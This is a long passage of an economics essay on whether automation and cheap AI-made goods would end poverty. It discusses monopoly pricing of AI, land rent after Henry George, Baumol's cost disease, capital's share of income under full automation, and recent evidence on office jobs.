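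If the owners live in the country and spend their profits there, national income no longer falls by the amount of the fees. If they buy more of what A produces, they raise demand for the displaced workers' labour, but they also push up A's prices, which everyone pays. The workers gain more if the owners hire carers and cooks than if they buy AI-made goods or bid for scarce land. Prices in B stay high however the owners spend their profits.

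In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) assume that the monopolist is domestic and that firms can use AI and people side by side. Because AI and people do the same job, the workers' wage has to equal the price of AI, so a monopolist that keeps AI expensive also keeps that wage up.

The paper's main numerical example assumes equal numbers of workers whom AI can replace and workers who can build AI. The table shows the results of the paper's equations when AI is four times as productive as the minimum needed for any firm to use it. All changes are relative to an economy without AI.

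| | Many competing AI firms | One AI firm |
|---|---|---|
| National output | +25% | +19% |
| Wage of workers AI can replace | −50% | −31% |
| Wage of workers who can build AI | +100% | +44% |
| AI profit as a share of the replaced workers' losses | 0% | 77% |

Without redistribution, the workers whom AI can replace are better off under the monopolist in this example. If the government broke up the company or capped its price, total output would rise but these workers' wage would fall further. With redistribution, they are better off under competition because it creates more income to share. Anyone who expects competition policy alone to protect displaced workers has to show that firms cannot easily mix people and AI, or that the workers would gain more from lower prices than they lost in pay.

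The government could instead tax the profits and use the money to compensate the replaced workers. In the example, even a tax that took nearly all of the monopolist's profit would cover only about three-quarters of their losses. Jackson and Kanik find that profits become large enough to cover the losses in full only when AI is about 5.9 times as productive as it must be for firms to start using it. Until then, the government would also have to tax the workers who build AI. Athey and Scott Morton warn that concentrated ownership, even by domestic firms, may also give the owners enough political power to make taxation difficult.

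Wide ownership of the AI supplier could return its fees to households without a tax. If every household held an equal share, the fees would come back as equal dividends, and a poor household that bought less than average would receive more than it paid. The high fees would still discourage some purchases and keep some firms from operating, so the country as a whole would lose something. Poor households would also need to own the shares already, because it would be a transfer if the government had to give them the shares first.

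## The case that land and other scarce goods would absorb the gains

Even if every replicated good sold at cost, households would still spend the money they saved on something else. Suppose two households want the same flat. After paying for food and clothes, one has $1,000 a month left and the other has $900, so the richer household gets the flat by offering slightly more than $900. Replicators then save each household $300 a month. The poorer household can now offer $1,200, so the richer one has to pay slightly more than that, and its whole saving goes to the landlord. This happens only if both households would spend all their spare money on the flat and nobody can build a second one.

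### Henry George on rent

The American journalist Henry George, in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), asked why poverty had survived a century of steam engines, railways and factories. He thought that someone in the previous century who foresaw these machines would have expected them to abolish want. Yet poverty seemed worst in the richest and most densely settled places. George knew that poor people owned things the rich had lacked a hundred years earlier, but he did not count this as progress unless the poor could also get more of the necessities. A beggar in a great city may enjoy many things that a backwoods farmer cannot and still be worse off.

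George argued that producing anything takes land as well as labour. The rent of a plot is what it yields beyond the worst land in use, given the same work and equipment. In his chapter *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, the worst land in use, graded 20, yields enough to pay ordinary wages but no rent. An invention then lets people produce the same amount with a tenth less labour and capital.

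People always want more, so they use the labor an invention saves to produce more, and the displaced workers move onto poorer land. Land graded 18 now yields what land graded 20 used to yield. If the displaced workers have to go down to grade 18 to find work, they earn exactly what they earned before. The owner of a plot graded 20, which used to earn no rent, can now charge about 2.

The result depends on how much slightly worse land is available. George noted that if land graded 19 could employ everyone the invention had displaced, workers and landowners would share the gain. If there was too little land even at grade 18, workers would have to use still poorer land, and wages would be lower than before the invention.

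George also argued that if machines replaced all labour, wages and interest would be zero and "rent would take everything". People without land would live on the charity of landowners. A world of replicators comes close to this limit, except that a machine running on piped gas might need very little land per kilogram of output.

George argued that a railway company's owners collect the benefit of faster transport if the company keeps its charges high, but that lower charges raise land values, so landowners collect the benefit instead. Similarly, breaking up a company that used its market power to overcharge for replicators might benefit landlords more than their tenants.

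George's conclusion was too strong as a general law. Real wages in industrial countries have risen a great deal since 1879, so landowners cannot have taken the whole gain from every invention. But landowners could still take part of the gain, and their share would depend on what people did with the money they saved.

### When cheap goods raise rents

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) works out when cheaper automated goods would raise scarcity rent and when they would lower it. In the model, households own a general-purpose resource, and some also own a good in fixed supply, such as land. Households can use the resource directly, or firms can turn it into automated goods. One unit of the resource makes *A* units of automated goods, and competition keeps their price, *q*, at cost, 1/*A*.

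A household has divided its budget well when the last dollar it spends on land gives it as much satisfaction as the last dollar it spends on the resource. Song assumes that the satisfaction from land is *β* log *s* and the satisfaction from the resource is *γ* log *z*. Here *s* and *z* are the amounts the household uses, and *β* and *γ* measure how much it cares about each. If land costs *p* a unit and the resource costs $1 a unit, the last dollar spent on land adds *β*/(*ps*) and the last dollar spent on the resource adds *γ*/*z*. Setting these equal gives

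*ps* = (*β*/*γ*)*z*

A household that cares equally about land and the resource therefore spends the same amount on each. Adding up all the households turns the left side into total rent, *pS*, where *S* is all the land there is. The right side becomes *β*/*γ* times all of the resource that households use directly. The economy starts with *M* of the resource and uses up *qX* of it to make *X* units of automated goods, which leaves *M* − *qX*. Rent uses up none of it, because one household simply pays another. Total scarcity rent is therefore

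*pS* = (*β*/*γ*)(*M* − *qX*)

If *M*, *β* and *γ* stay the same, rent rises only when real spending on automated goods, *qX*, falls. A lower price does not always reduce this spending, because households may buy so much more that they spend as much as before. In the table, *M* is 100, *β* equals *γ*, and the price of automated goods falls by 90 percent.

| | Price of automated goods | Quantity bought | Spending on them | Total rent |
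|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1.00 | 40 | $40 | $60 |
| Demand grows 2.5 times | $0.10 | 100 | $10 | $90 |
| Demand grows 10 times | $0.10 | 400 | $40 | $60 |
| Demand grows 12.5 times | $0.10 | 500 | $50 | $50 |

Song also finds a test for how much demand will grow, which is exact when all households are alike. Suppose a household's supply of automated goods doubles. If one more unit is then worth less than half as much to it as before, its spending on these goods will fall as they get cheaper, and rent will rise. If one more unit is worth more than half as much, the opposite happens. People probably tire of extra bread and coats fairly quickly, so cheap necessities seem likely to raise rents. New products that people could always use more of would lower them.

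George expected endless wants to raise rent, because making more goods takes more land. Endless wants lower rent in Song's model, since the extra goods require only the general resource. George's version fits a replicator better if producing its energy and feedstock takes a lot of land.

Higher rent does not necessarily make tenants worse off. Suppose the economy in the table consists of ten households with $10 of the resource each, and one of them owns no land. This tenant initially spends $4 on automated goods and $3 on rent, leaving $3. After the price of automated goods falls and demand for them grows 2.5 times, the tenant spends $1 on them and $4.50 on rent, leaving $4.50. The tenant uses the same amount of land as before and has more of everything else, because only half of the $3 saved on automated goods goes to the landlord. If households cared more about land than about the resource,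 landlords would take more than half.

The household that spends 40 percent of its budget on rent would lose all it gained from 90 percent cheaper food and manufactured goods if its rent rose by 79 percent. If rent rose by 50 percent, as in the second row of the table, the household would still be 13 percent better off. But if only clothing and groceries became cheaper, as in the narrow count for the poorest fifth of American households, a 30 percent rise in housing costs would cancel the gain, and a 50 percent rise would leave those households about 8 percent worse off. Song's numbers and those in the table are illustrations, not forecasts of how far rents would rise.

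### Who gets the land

The model also gives a rule for how much of the scarce good each household gets to use. Once households have bought their automated goods, a household's share of the land is

*u* = (1 − *δ*)*μ* + *δε*

Here *μ* is its share of the purchasing power that households have left, before counting income from land, and *ε* is its share of land ownership. The weight *δ* is *β*/(*β* + *γ*), which is one half if people care equally about land and the resource.

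With that weight, a household that has 1 percent of the purchasing power and owns no land gets to use 0.5 percent of the land. A household that has the same purchasing power and owns 3 percent of the land gets to use 2 percent. If automation halves the landless household's share of purchasing power, the share of land it uses falls to 0.25 percent, however cheap automated goods have become.

Dividing land ownership equally can make access to land less equal. Suppose one household has 3 percent of the purchasing power and 1 percent of the land, while another has 1 percent of the purchasing power and 3 percent of the land. Each can use 2 percent of the land. If a reform gave each household ownership of 2 percent, the one with more purchasing power could use 2.5 percent and the other 1.5 percent. This could happen in a country where poor farmers owned land and well-paid city workers did not.

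All of this assumes competitive pricing. Song acknowledges that if firms had market power, automated goods could stay expensive, and owners who spent their profits on land would also leave tenants with a smaller share of it.

Fixed inputs don't always earn a lasting rent, either. In one of Song's simulations, better technology lets a fixed stock of computers meet a fixed demand with less and less of the general resource, and the computers' rent falls from 64.28 units to almost zero. In another, computing capacity strictly limits output and people keep wanting more than it allows, so the rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53. A scarce feedstock would absorb the gains from replicators only if it kept limiting what they could make.

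Song compares two forms of redistribution. A government could give people automated goods that they are not allowed to resell, or cash worth the same amount. Cash leaves people at least as well off by their own judgement, because they can buy the same goods or something they want more. But some people would spend the cash on housing. If the aim is to guarantee everyone a minimum amount of food or clothing, giving them the goods directly is the cheapest way.

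### Services that need people

A replicator cannot copy a teacher's time either. William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) explains why services like teaching tend to become more expensive as factories become more productive. Someone buying an air conditioner does not care how much labour went into it, but in a classroom or a concert hall, labour is much of what the customer is paying for. A half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of work, and audiences would object if the players tried to use less.

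Suppose productivity and wages in manufacturing both rise by 2 percent a year. The labour cost of a manufactured good stays the same, because each worker earns more but also makes more. Concert halls have to raise pay too, or their musicians will eventually find other work. The musicians cannot play a piece any faster, so the cost of a concert rises by 2 percent a year and doubles in about 35 years. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

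Baumol expected people to give up some of these services. Handmade furniture and grand houses with large staffs would become rare luxuries, and amateurs would take over some crafts and performances. Where people kept buying a service, as they did with education, it would employ a growing share of the workforce. If people kept buying services and goods in the same proportions, nearly everyone would eventually work in services, and growth in output per worker would slow towards zero.

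Workers whose pay keeps up with everyone else's do not lose from this, because an hour of their pay buys as much of a musician's time as before and more manufactured goods. People whose incomes lag behind do worse. The review article *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* quotes Baumol's later remark that the cost disease "disproportionally affects the poor". It also shows that American prices for health care, education and child care rose faster than consumer prices in general between 1990 and 2020, while clothing and food became relatively cheaper. In an example from *Another cost disease*, being able to buy mountains of bread is little consolation to someone who cannot afford health care.

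Replicators might not have the same effect. In Baumol's model, service workers' pay rises because manufacturing wages are rising. If factories employed nobody, displaced workers would compete for service jobs, which could hold down pay and prices. Robots that could teach or nurse would also make those services cheap for anyone who did not insist on a human.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), thinks that many people would insist on having a person do certain kinds of work. Starbucks, for example, automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas. Imas expects spending to move towards the "relational sector", meaning work that people value partly because a person does it, such as nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and craft.

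This prediction rests partly on past changes in spending. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of the historical shift between farming, manufacturing and services, while changes in relative prices explain about a quarter. If cheap goods made people richer, they would buy more of those goods and also more of the things that rich people buy now.

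Some of that demand is for status. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others would be unable to get it. Imas and Graelin Mandel found that exclusivity raised the value of a human-made art print by 44 percent, but of an AI-generated one by only 21 percent. No machine could supply this exclusivity to everyone, because it depends on other people going without.

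Poor people can do without exclusive prints, but access to things they need sometimes depends on status. A machine could copy a degree certificate but could not give every applicant an advantage over the others. The law article *Inequality in abundance* (2022) argues that cheap goods alone would not end the anxiety and competition for status found in unequal societies, where people work longer hours to get ahead and buy things to show their rank.

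The economist Philip Trammell doubts that services performed by people will keep their appeal. In a reply to Imas, he noted that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers, probably because inventors have kept giving them new things to buy. Imas answered that performers are too narrow an example, since care, education, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans.

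Even if Imas is right about demand, the effect on poverty is uncertain. Poor households would pay more for care and teaching, but some of their members would earn a living from that work. Some readers objected that a small class of rich owners could not employ everyone else, and that workers competing to serve them might earn very little. Imas does not claim that labour will keep its share of national income, and accepts that land, energy and computing power may also absorb much of that income.

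### Yudkowsky's puzzle

In July 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, asked why a hundredfold rise in productivity since peasant farming had not ended poverty. He used "poverty" to mean something closer to desperation than to low consumption, such as having to work sixty hours a week for an abusive boss to get by.

Yudkowsky imagined a country, Anoxistan, where everyone has a huge flat, good food and free public transport, but the air contains almost no oxygen. The poorest people work sixty-hour weeks to buy enough oxygen to live, and take shallow breaths so that their children can have more. They own far more clothes than a medieval peasant, but they are still poor because they are short of one necessity. In a rich country today, that necessity might be a home near a safe school.

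Yudkowsky called whatever keeps poverty going the "Poverty Equilibrium" and said he did not understand it. The puzzle also made him doubt that a basic income would end poverty, so it gives little support to redistribution. He thought rents in San Francisco might rise by the full amount of the payment, and police departments that raised money from fines might impose more of them. He accepted that poor people might still end up somewhat better off.

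Several readers raised good objections to the premise. One pointed out that Americans' average working year had fallen from about 2,000 hours in 1950 to about 1,760. Another found that the best-paid tenth of Americans now work 4.4 hours a week more than the worst-paid tenth, so long hours are a poor sign of poverty. A European replied that in many parts of Europe nobody has to work a sixty-hour week to send a child to a safe school. If countries with similar technology differ this much, their laws and institutions probably explain much of the puzzle.

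Other readers thought George had already identified the force Yudkowsky was looking for. They argued that landlords would take most of a basic income unless the government also taxed the value of land. But rents need not absorb a payment that the government funds by taxing other households. In Song's model, moving money from rich to poor raises the price of land only if poor households would spend more of an extra dollar on land than rich ones would. If both would spend the same share of it, the price does not change and poor households get a larger share of the land.

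San Francisco is also an extreme case, because it is so hard to build there. If people received a payment wherever they lived, some of them could more easily move somewhere cheaper. Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied an American trial that gave people $1,000 a month, and found that recipients did not move into better jobs. But trials that pay only a small number of people are weak evidence of what would happen to rents if everyone got the money.

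These replies weaken the claim that some hidden force always restores poverty, but they do not refute the Anoxistan story's point that one expensive necessity can be enough to keep people poor. Such a necessity may not have to stay expensive, however.

### Whether housing has to stay scarce

Anoxistan's government can afford to give everyone a huge flat because building skyscrapers is legal there. In real cities the supply of land is nearly fixed, but the supply of homes depends on how densely builders can build and how much of the surrounding land people can reach.

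Song's equation gives total household spending on the scarce good, and the price per unit depends on how many units there are. In the example where total rent rises from $60 to $90, rent per home would stay the same if the number of homes grew by 50 percent and fall by a quarter if it doubled. This calculation leaves out the resources builders would use. Song notes that the model's simple prediction about land prices no longer holds once higher rents lead to more construction.

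Cheaper construction would make it worthwhile to build more homes on each plot of land. If a plot rents for $10,000 a month, the land cost per flat is $1,000 with ten flats and $250 with forty. Allowing forty flats per plot across a whole city would bring rents down, but allowing them on a single plot would mostly benefit its owner, who could still charge tenants the going rate.

A replicator could make the walls and lifts, but builders would still need permission to build. San Francisco's housing supply responds very little to prices, largely because of legal limits on building, whereas construction in the United States as a whole rises when prices do. Relaxing the limits would not count as redistribution. If they stay in place, subsidies may mostly raise prices, a pattern the policy researchers Steven Teles, Samuel Hammond and Daniel Takash named "cost disease socialism" in 2021.

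Cheap transport would make more land useful too. If people could travel twice as fast, they could live twice as far from work, which would put four times as much land within reach. The owners of the newly accessible land would gain, as George observed of the railways. But landlords in the centre would face more competition, and tenants could keep part of the saving, much as George's workers did when there was enough land graded 19 to employ them all.

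## The case that people without capital would lose their income

Someone without a dollar can't buy a $1 coat. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the manager of a robot factory predicts that robots will reduce the price of goods to zero and end poverty. In *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, Sachs and Benzell examine whether he would have been right. In their model, more productive robots raise output at first, but firms then need less labour, which can lower wages and consumption.

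Without transfers, a household lives on wages, income from property such as shares, or gifts. If machines did all the paid work, it would have only property income and gifts.

### From complements to substitutes

In December 2025 Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a widely discussed version of this argument. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without strong redistribution, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty's claim was wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

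In the past, labour and capital were complements, meaning each made the other more useful. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and each worker earned more. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. If they dig until the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but its price falls so much that their combined income drops.

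Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. When capital per worker grows *k* times, the ratio of capital income to labour income is multiplied by

*k*^((*η* − 1)/*η*)

where *η* is the elasticity. If *η* is below 1, extra capital raises the labour share, the part of national income paid for work. If *η* is above 1, extra capital lowers it. The table applies the standard production formula to an economy whose labour share starts at 60 percent.

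| Capital per worker | Labour share if *η* is 0.5 | Wage if *η* is 0.5 | Labour share if *η* is 2 | Wage if *η* is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 60% | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 94% | 2.4 times | 32% | 1.9 times |
| 100 times as much | 99% | 2.7 times | 13% | 4.6 times |

Most estimates for the past put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other, below 1. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to raise it above 1, because robots that don't need human workers stay useful as their number grows. The share of income paid to the robots' owners would then rise towards 100 percent.

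### Who owns the capital

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. Among American households, the richest 1 percent hold 54 percent of publicly traded shares and the poorest half hold 1 percent. If all income came from shares and nobody's holdings changed, the average person in the poorest half would receive 2 percent of the national average. The economy would have to grow fiftyfold before that person received as much as the average American does today. Even then, the 42 percent of Americans who own no shares would have no income.

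Many poorer families own a home, and property makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of the population. Trammell and Patel doubt that owning a home would help them much, because an ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help build robots, and most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people. George would have expected the land under the house to gain value, but a family that lives in its only house can't easily spend that gain.

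Poor countries might lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment and methods that make their underused labour more productive. That would stop working if labour were no longer needed. Some could sell natural resources instead, but Trammell and Patel put the natural resource share of world income at only about 5 percent, and foreigners own much of the resource wealth in poor countries. Losing this route to growth would matter a great deal for absolute poverty, because a government in a country with few robots would have little to tax even if it wanted to redistribute.

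### A small share of a large income

A collapse in the labour share would not by itself make workers poor, as Nordhaus implied in his remark about growing "crumbs". In the bottom row of the table, the labour share falls to 13 percent when *η* is 2, yet wages are 4.6 times as high as before. If national income grew a hundredfold while the labour share fell from 60 percent to 1 percent, total wages would rise by two-thirds, but if the share fell to 0.1 percent, they would drop by 83 percent.

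In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel wrote that under full automation "absolute wages may even be very high". Their main claim is therefore about inequality, and it supports a forecast of relative poverty much better than one of absolute poverty. People with no wages and no property would be poor by either standard, but the essay does not show that wages would disappear.

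Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that theory alone cannot settle whether wages would fall. They would tend to fall if robots were perfect substitutes for people and the economy had decreasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the workers and machines less than doubled output. This could happen if there were less land and fewer minerals for each worker or robot. If doubling the workers and machines did double output, adding a robot that could do a person's job would be like adding a person to the population, which need not lower wages.

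Wages could also fall if investment shifted from workers' tools to robots. The steel and electricity that now equip a carpenter could instead go into a robot that works alone. If robots improved much faster than carpenters' tools, investors would put almost everything into robots, and the carpenter would be left with little to work with. In Trammell's example, wages fall towards zero even though land is not scarce.

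### Two replies

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), accepts that automation could raise capital's share of income but thinks labour's share would fall to zero only in a "knife-edge" case. A zero share requires either that people have no advantage over machines in any task, or that capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. Capital can keep growing only if each new machine earns enough to replace the value it loses and still reward the saver for waiting.

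Fast progress makes last year's machines obsolete, which makes it harder for capital to keep growing. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a return of 3 percent, a new machine must earn 33 percent of its price a year, however many machines already exist. If new machines earned less than that, capital would stop growing, perhaps when its share of income had reached 70 or 80 percent.

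This is a fair objection to the forecast that labour income would fall to zero, but it gives poor households only limited reassurance. A lorry driver whose job disappears gains nothing if workers as a whole still receive 20 percent of national income.

Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a progressive worldwide tax on capital. If savers responded to the tax by investing in fewer machines, the remaining workers would have less equipment and earn lower wages. But the tax could not lower the wages of people who earn none, and they would gain from any payments it funded.

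In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's assumptions would lead to unlimited inequality, but does not think inequality itself is the problem. Someone with a thousand times today's income could live very well even if other people owned galaxies. Mowshowitz is much more worried about people with nothing, because prices would fall but "anyone without enough capital starves anyway".

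In such a rich world, a very small tax would prevent this poverty. Private charity might also prevent it, since the cost would be small compared with total wealth. Poverty could therefore end without redistribution, but only if the owners of capital chose to be generous. Mowshowitz also doubts that human owners would keep their property once AI systems were more capable than they were. If they lost it, owning shares would not protect anyone.

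### Why technology can raise wages

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) makes a strong argument on the other side. It proves that new technology must raise the average real wage if markets are competitive, doubling every input doubles output, the interest rate stays constant, and the prices of investment goods, such as machines, do not rise relative to those of consumer goods.

Suppose a simple economy has one good, which people can either consume or use as a machine. It produces $100 of output a year using $400 of machines. Interest and wear cost 10 percent of the machines' value, or $40, and workers receive the other $60. An invention then raises output to $110 from the same workers and machines. Because anyone can build another machine and rent it out at the usual 10 percent, competition holds the machine owners' income at $40, and the workers receive $70.

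In symbols, total wages are

*wL* = *F* − *X* − (*r* + *δ*)*K*

Here *w* is the wage, *L* is the number of workers, *F* is output, *X* is the cost of materials, *K* is the value of the machines, *r* is the interest rate and *δ* is the rate at which machines wear out. Firms may respond to the invention by buying more machines, but they stop when the next one would just pay for itself. At that point, a small change in the number of machines changes output and costs by the same amount, so the direct gain from the invention goes to labour. People can make more machines but cannot quickly make more workers, so workers are the scarce input and are paid for that scarcity.

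The condition on investment goods matters when machines and consumer goods have different prices. If machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods, the owners of existing machines earn less in real terms, which leaves more for labour. Caselli and Manning note that most data show this relative price fall. A replicator that made cheap copies of itself would probably meet the condition, but one that could make everything except replicators might not.

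They also give an example in which the average wage falls. One group of workers makes consumer goods and another makes machines. An invention then makes machines much more useful in producing consumer goods, so the price of machines rises. The machine-makers gain, but the other workers may lose more than the machine-makers gain, and the difference goes to the owners of machines.

Even when the average wage rises, most workers could lose, and some might find no work at any wage. In a separate result, Caselli and Manning prove that at least one kind of worker must gain. If workers can move freely between occupations, everybody gains, because employers cannot cut pay in one occupation without losing workers to the others. Free movement is more realistic for an 18-year-old choosing a career than for a 55-year-old lorry driver. *Robot arithmetic* (2019), the published version of their paper, is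 more cautious and calls it "unlikely" that all workers would lose.

### Where the critics disagree with the theorem

Each group of critics denies a different assumption. The last column of the table follows the extra $10 from the example.

| Position | Assumption it denies | Where the extra $10 could go |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful sellers would keep prices high | Competition | To sellers, through larger markups |
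| Land and other scarce goods would absorb the gains | Labour is the only input in fixed supply | To owners of the scarce input |
| People without capital would lose their income | There is one kind of worker, or workers can easily switch | To other workers, while some lose their jobs |

Markups can overturn the result that some workers must gain only if the new technology raises them, as might happen if one company controlled the technology. Athey and Scott Morton's double harm, in which displaced workers also face a monopolist's prices, depends on such control. Caselli and Manning also accept that if robots needed a rare mineral, its owners could receive the gains instead of workers.

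Trammell and Patel's argument about interest rates also challenges the theorem. They expect rates under full automation to be many times higher than 5 percent, because robots that build robots would offer enormous returns. If interest and wear together rose from 10 to 15 percent in the example, $400 worth of machines would cost $60 a year. Workers would get the remaining $50 of the $110, less than they had before the invention. Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason for interest rates to rise, but they compared economies that had stopped growing. An economy of self-copying machines might grow very fast for a long time.

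The theorem is weakest when robots can do everything people can. Labour is then no longer scarce, because factories can produce substitutes for it. Caselli and Manning conclude that wages and all prices would eventually fall to zero, which they call "total abundance". But this does not show how much an hour's pay would buy during the transition. As with the coat-maker, that would depend on whether other costs fell as fast as wages. They say that studying the transition would take a different model.

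### Wages and the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy in which computers can do all useful work if they have enough computing power. The paper's term for this, "compute", includes the energy and machinery that physical jobs need. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

The economy gradually automates all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. People may keep some other jobs, such as hospitality or live performance, but these would not bring ever-higher pay. Nobody would pay a worker more than it costs to do the same work with compute. For workers who compete directly with machines, the wage settles at

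*W* = *A* × *CEU*

where *A* is how much output one more unit of compute produces, and *CEU* is the amount of compute needed to replace the worker in the hardest task that worker can do. As compute keeps growing and wages do not, the labour share approaches zero.

Restrepo measures the price of compute in goods, and if compute makes the goods, they become cheaper along with it, so very cheap computing need not mean very low wages. Suppose a unit of compute can produce 0.02 loaves of bread, and replacing an hour of cleaning takes 500 units. A cleaner then earns 10 loaves an hour. The table shows how better software could change that wage.

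| | Loaves per unit of compute | Compute to replace an hour of cleaning | Cleaner's hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 500 units | 10 loaves |
| All work needs half as much compute | 0.04 | 250 units | 10 loaves |
| Only cleaning needs less compute | 0.02 | 50 units | 1 loaf |

Cleaners would become poor if software got better at cleaning much faster than at producing what cleaners buy. They would also become poor if bread needed scarce land that compute could not replace. Better software for other jobs would help cleaners by making what those jobs produce cheaper.

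Restrepo also proves that workers' total wages would not fall below their level before automation. If they did, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they had produced before. Their work would then add more to the economy than it had outside the zone, which cannot happen in a competitive market that already uses everyone efficiently.

This argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers in a real zone without AI would also need land, buildings and tools, and would have to outbid the automated economy for them. Restrepo replies that wages and land rent together would still rise. That would help landowners, but tenants could still lose. The guarantee also covers only the total, so people whose skills are easy to copy could earn very little while other workers became rich.

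The speed of the change depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate jobs gradually and workers have time to move to other work, but if the limit is software, a breakthrough can eliminate a kind of work almost at once. When machines can do the last task that was left to a group of workers, their pay drops suddenly.

### When the average rises and the poorest lose

In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, first released in May 2026, University of Michigan mathematician Erhan Bayraktar models how people without capital could lose their income when households differ in skills and savings. Markets in the model are "incomplete" because households cannot insure against their skills losing value. They can only save, and those with little wealth have to live mainly on their pay.

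Bayraktar compares two scenarios. In the adverse one, automation replaces many low-skilled tasks, makes old equipment obsolete and makes it harder for workers to gain skills. In the productivity-led one, the gains in output are larger and fewer tasks disappear. All changes in the table are relative to the same economy without automation.

| | Adverse scenario | Productivity-led scenario |
|---|---|---|
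| Total household consumption | −51% | +18% |
| Capital | −20% | +63% |
| Pay of a low-skilled worker | −78% | −26% |
| Pay of a high-skilled worker | +42% | +89% |

Output and the total wage bill also rise in the productivity-led scenario, but average consumption among low-skilled households with little wealth falls 17 percent, from 0.844 to 0.702. The model measures income and consumption in goods, so these losses already account for goods becoming cheaper to make. Low-skilled households with more capital are better protected because property income replaces some of their lost pay.

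These are scenarios, not forecasts, and the results depend heavily on how easily people can gain skills. With the same amount of automation as in the adverse scenario, consumption is almost twice as high if automation helps low-skilled workers move up instead of holding them back. Bayraktar also treats all output as a single good, so the model cannot show what would happen if food became nearly free while rent did not.

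Competition might lead firms to cut more jobs than even their owners would want. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) points out that a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, while all the firms in its market share the loss of that worker's spending. Suppose automating a $100 job saves $70 and reduces spending in the market by $35. With ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of the $35. In the model, the ten firms would automate almost twice as many jobs as they would if they decided together. A basic income would help the displaced workers but would not change this incentive, so the paper proposes a tax on automation. In the basic version of the model, however, firms produce as much as before, so the lost spending lowers prices, which hurts the firms but helps anyone who still has an income.

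### What has happened to jobs so far

American office employment has weakened since AI systems such as ChatGPT spread. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a November estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

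The size of the gap depends on the trend chosen for comparison. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, estimates a gap of three million jobs by assuming that the industries that employ most office workers would have kept growing by 1.9 percent a year, as they did from 2015 to 2019. Neither figure shows how many jobs AI eliminated, because comparing employment with a past trend doesn't show why it fell below that trend.

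Companies had other reasons to hire fewer people. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) lists overhiring during the pandemic, more efficient ways of working, and cost-cutting by firms that expect AI to raise productivity. So some of the missing jobs may reflect what managers expect AI to do rather than what it already does. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) gives similar causes. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject, since it was founded to help workers adapt to AI and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak, *AI is plowing through the workplace*, 2026).

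Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported that output in these office industries has kept growing while employment has fallen. Automation would produce this pattern, but so could staff cuts at companies that had hired too many people.

Studies that compare workers more and less exposed to AI provide better evidence about cause. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that among graduates in the most exposed subjects, employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries. But the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have hurt graduates in these subjects the most.

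Most of this evidence is about graduates and office workers, who are less likely to be poor than cleaners or shop assistants. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the asset manager Apollo, examined pay across 321 occupations. It found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations that used AI most, and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while the highest-paid had no significant change. If other researchers confirm this, AI may already be holding down the pay of people with few savings, even where it has not taken their jobs.

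## How a seller sets prices when production costs almost nothing

Competition pushes prices down towards marginal cost. A monopolist, the only seller of something without close substitutes, can instead choose whatever price earns the most profit. A higher price brings in more from each remaining customer but drives others away, so the most profitable price depends on how many people stop buying as it rises.

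### Two kinds of demand

Suppose only one company sells coats, and 100 people each want one. The keenest would pay about $100, the next $99, and so on down to almost nothing. On a graph, this demand is a straight line. If the company charges *P*, about 100 − *P* people buy, and its profit is

(*P* − *c*)(*a* − *P*)

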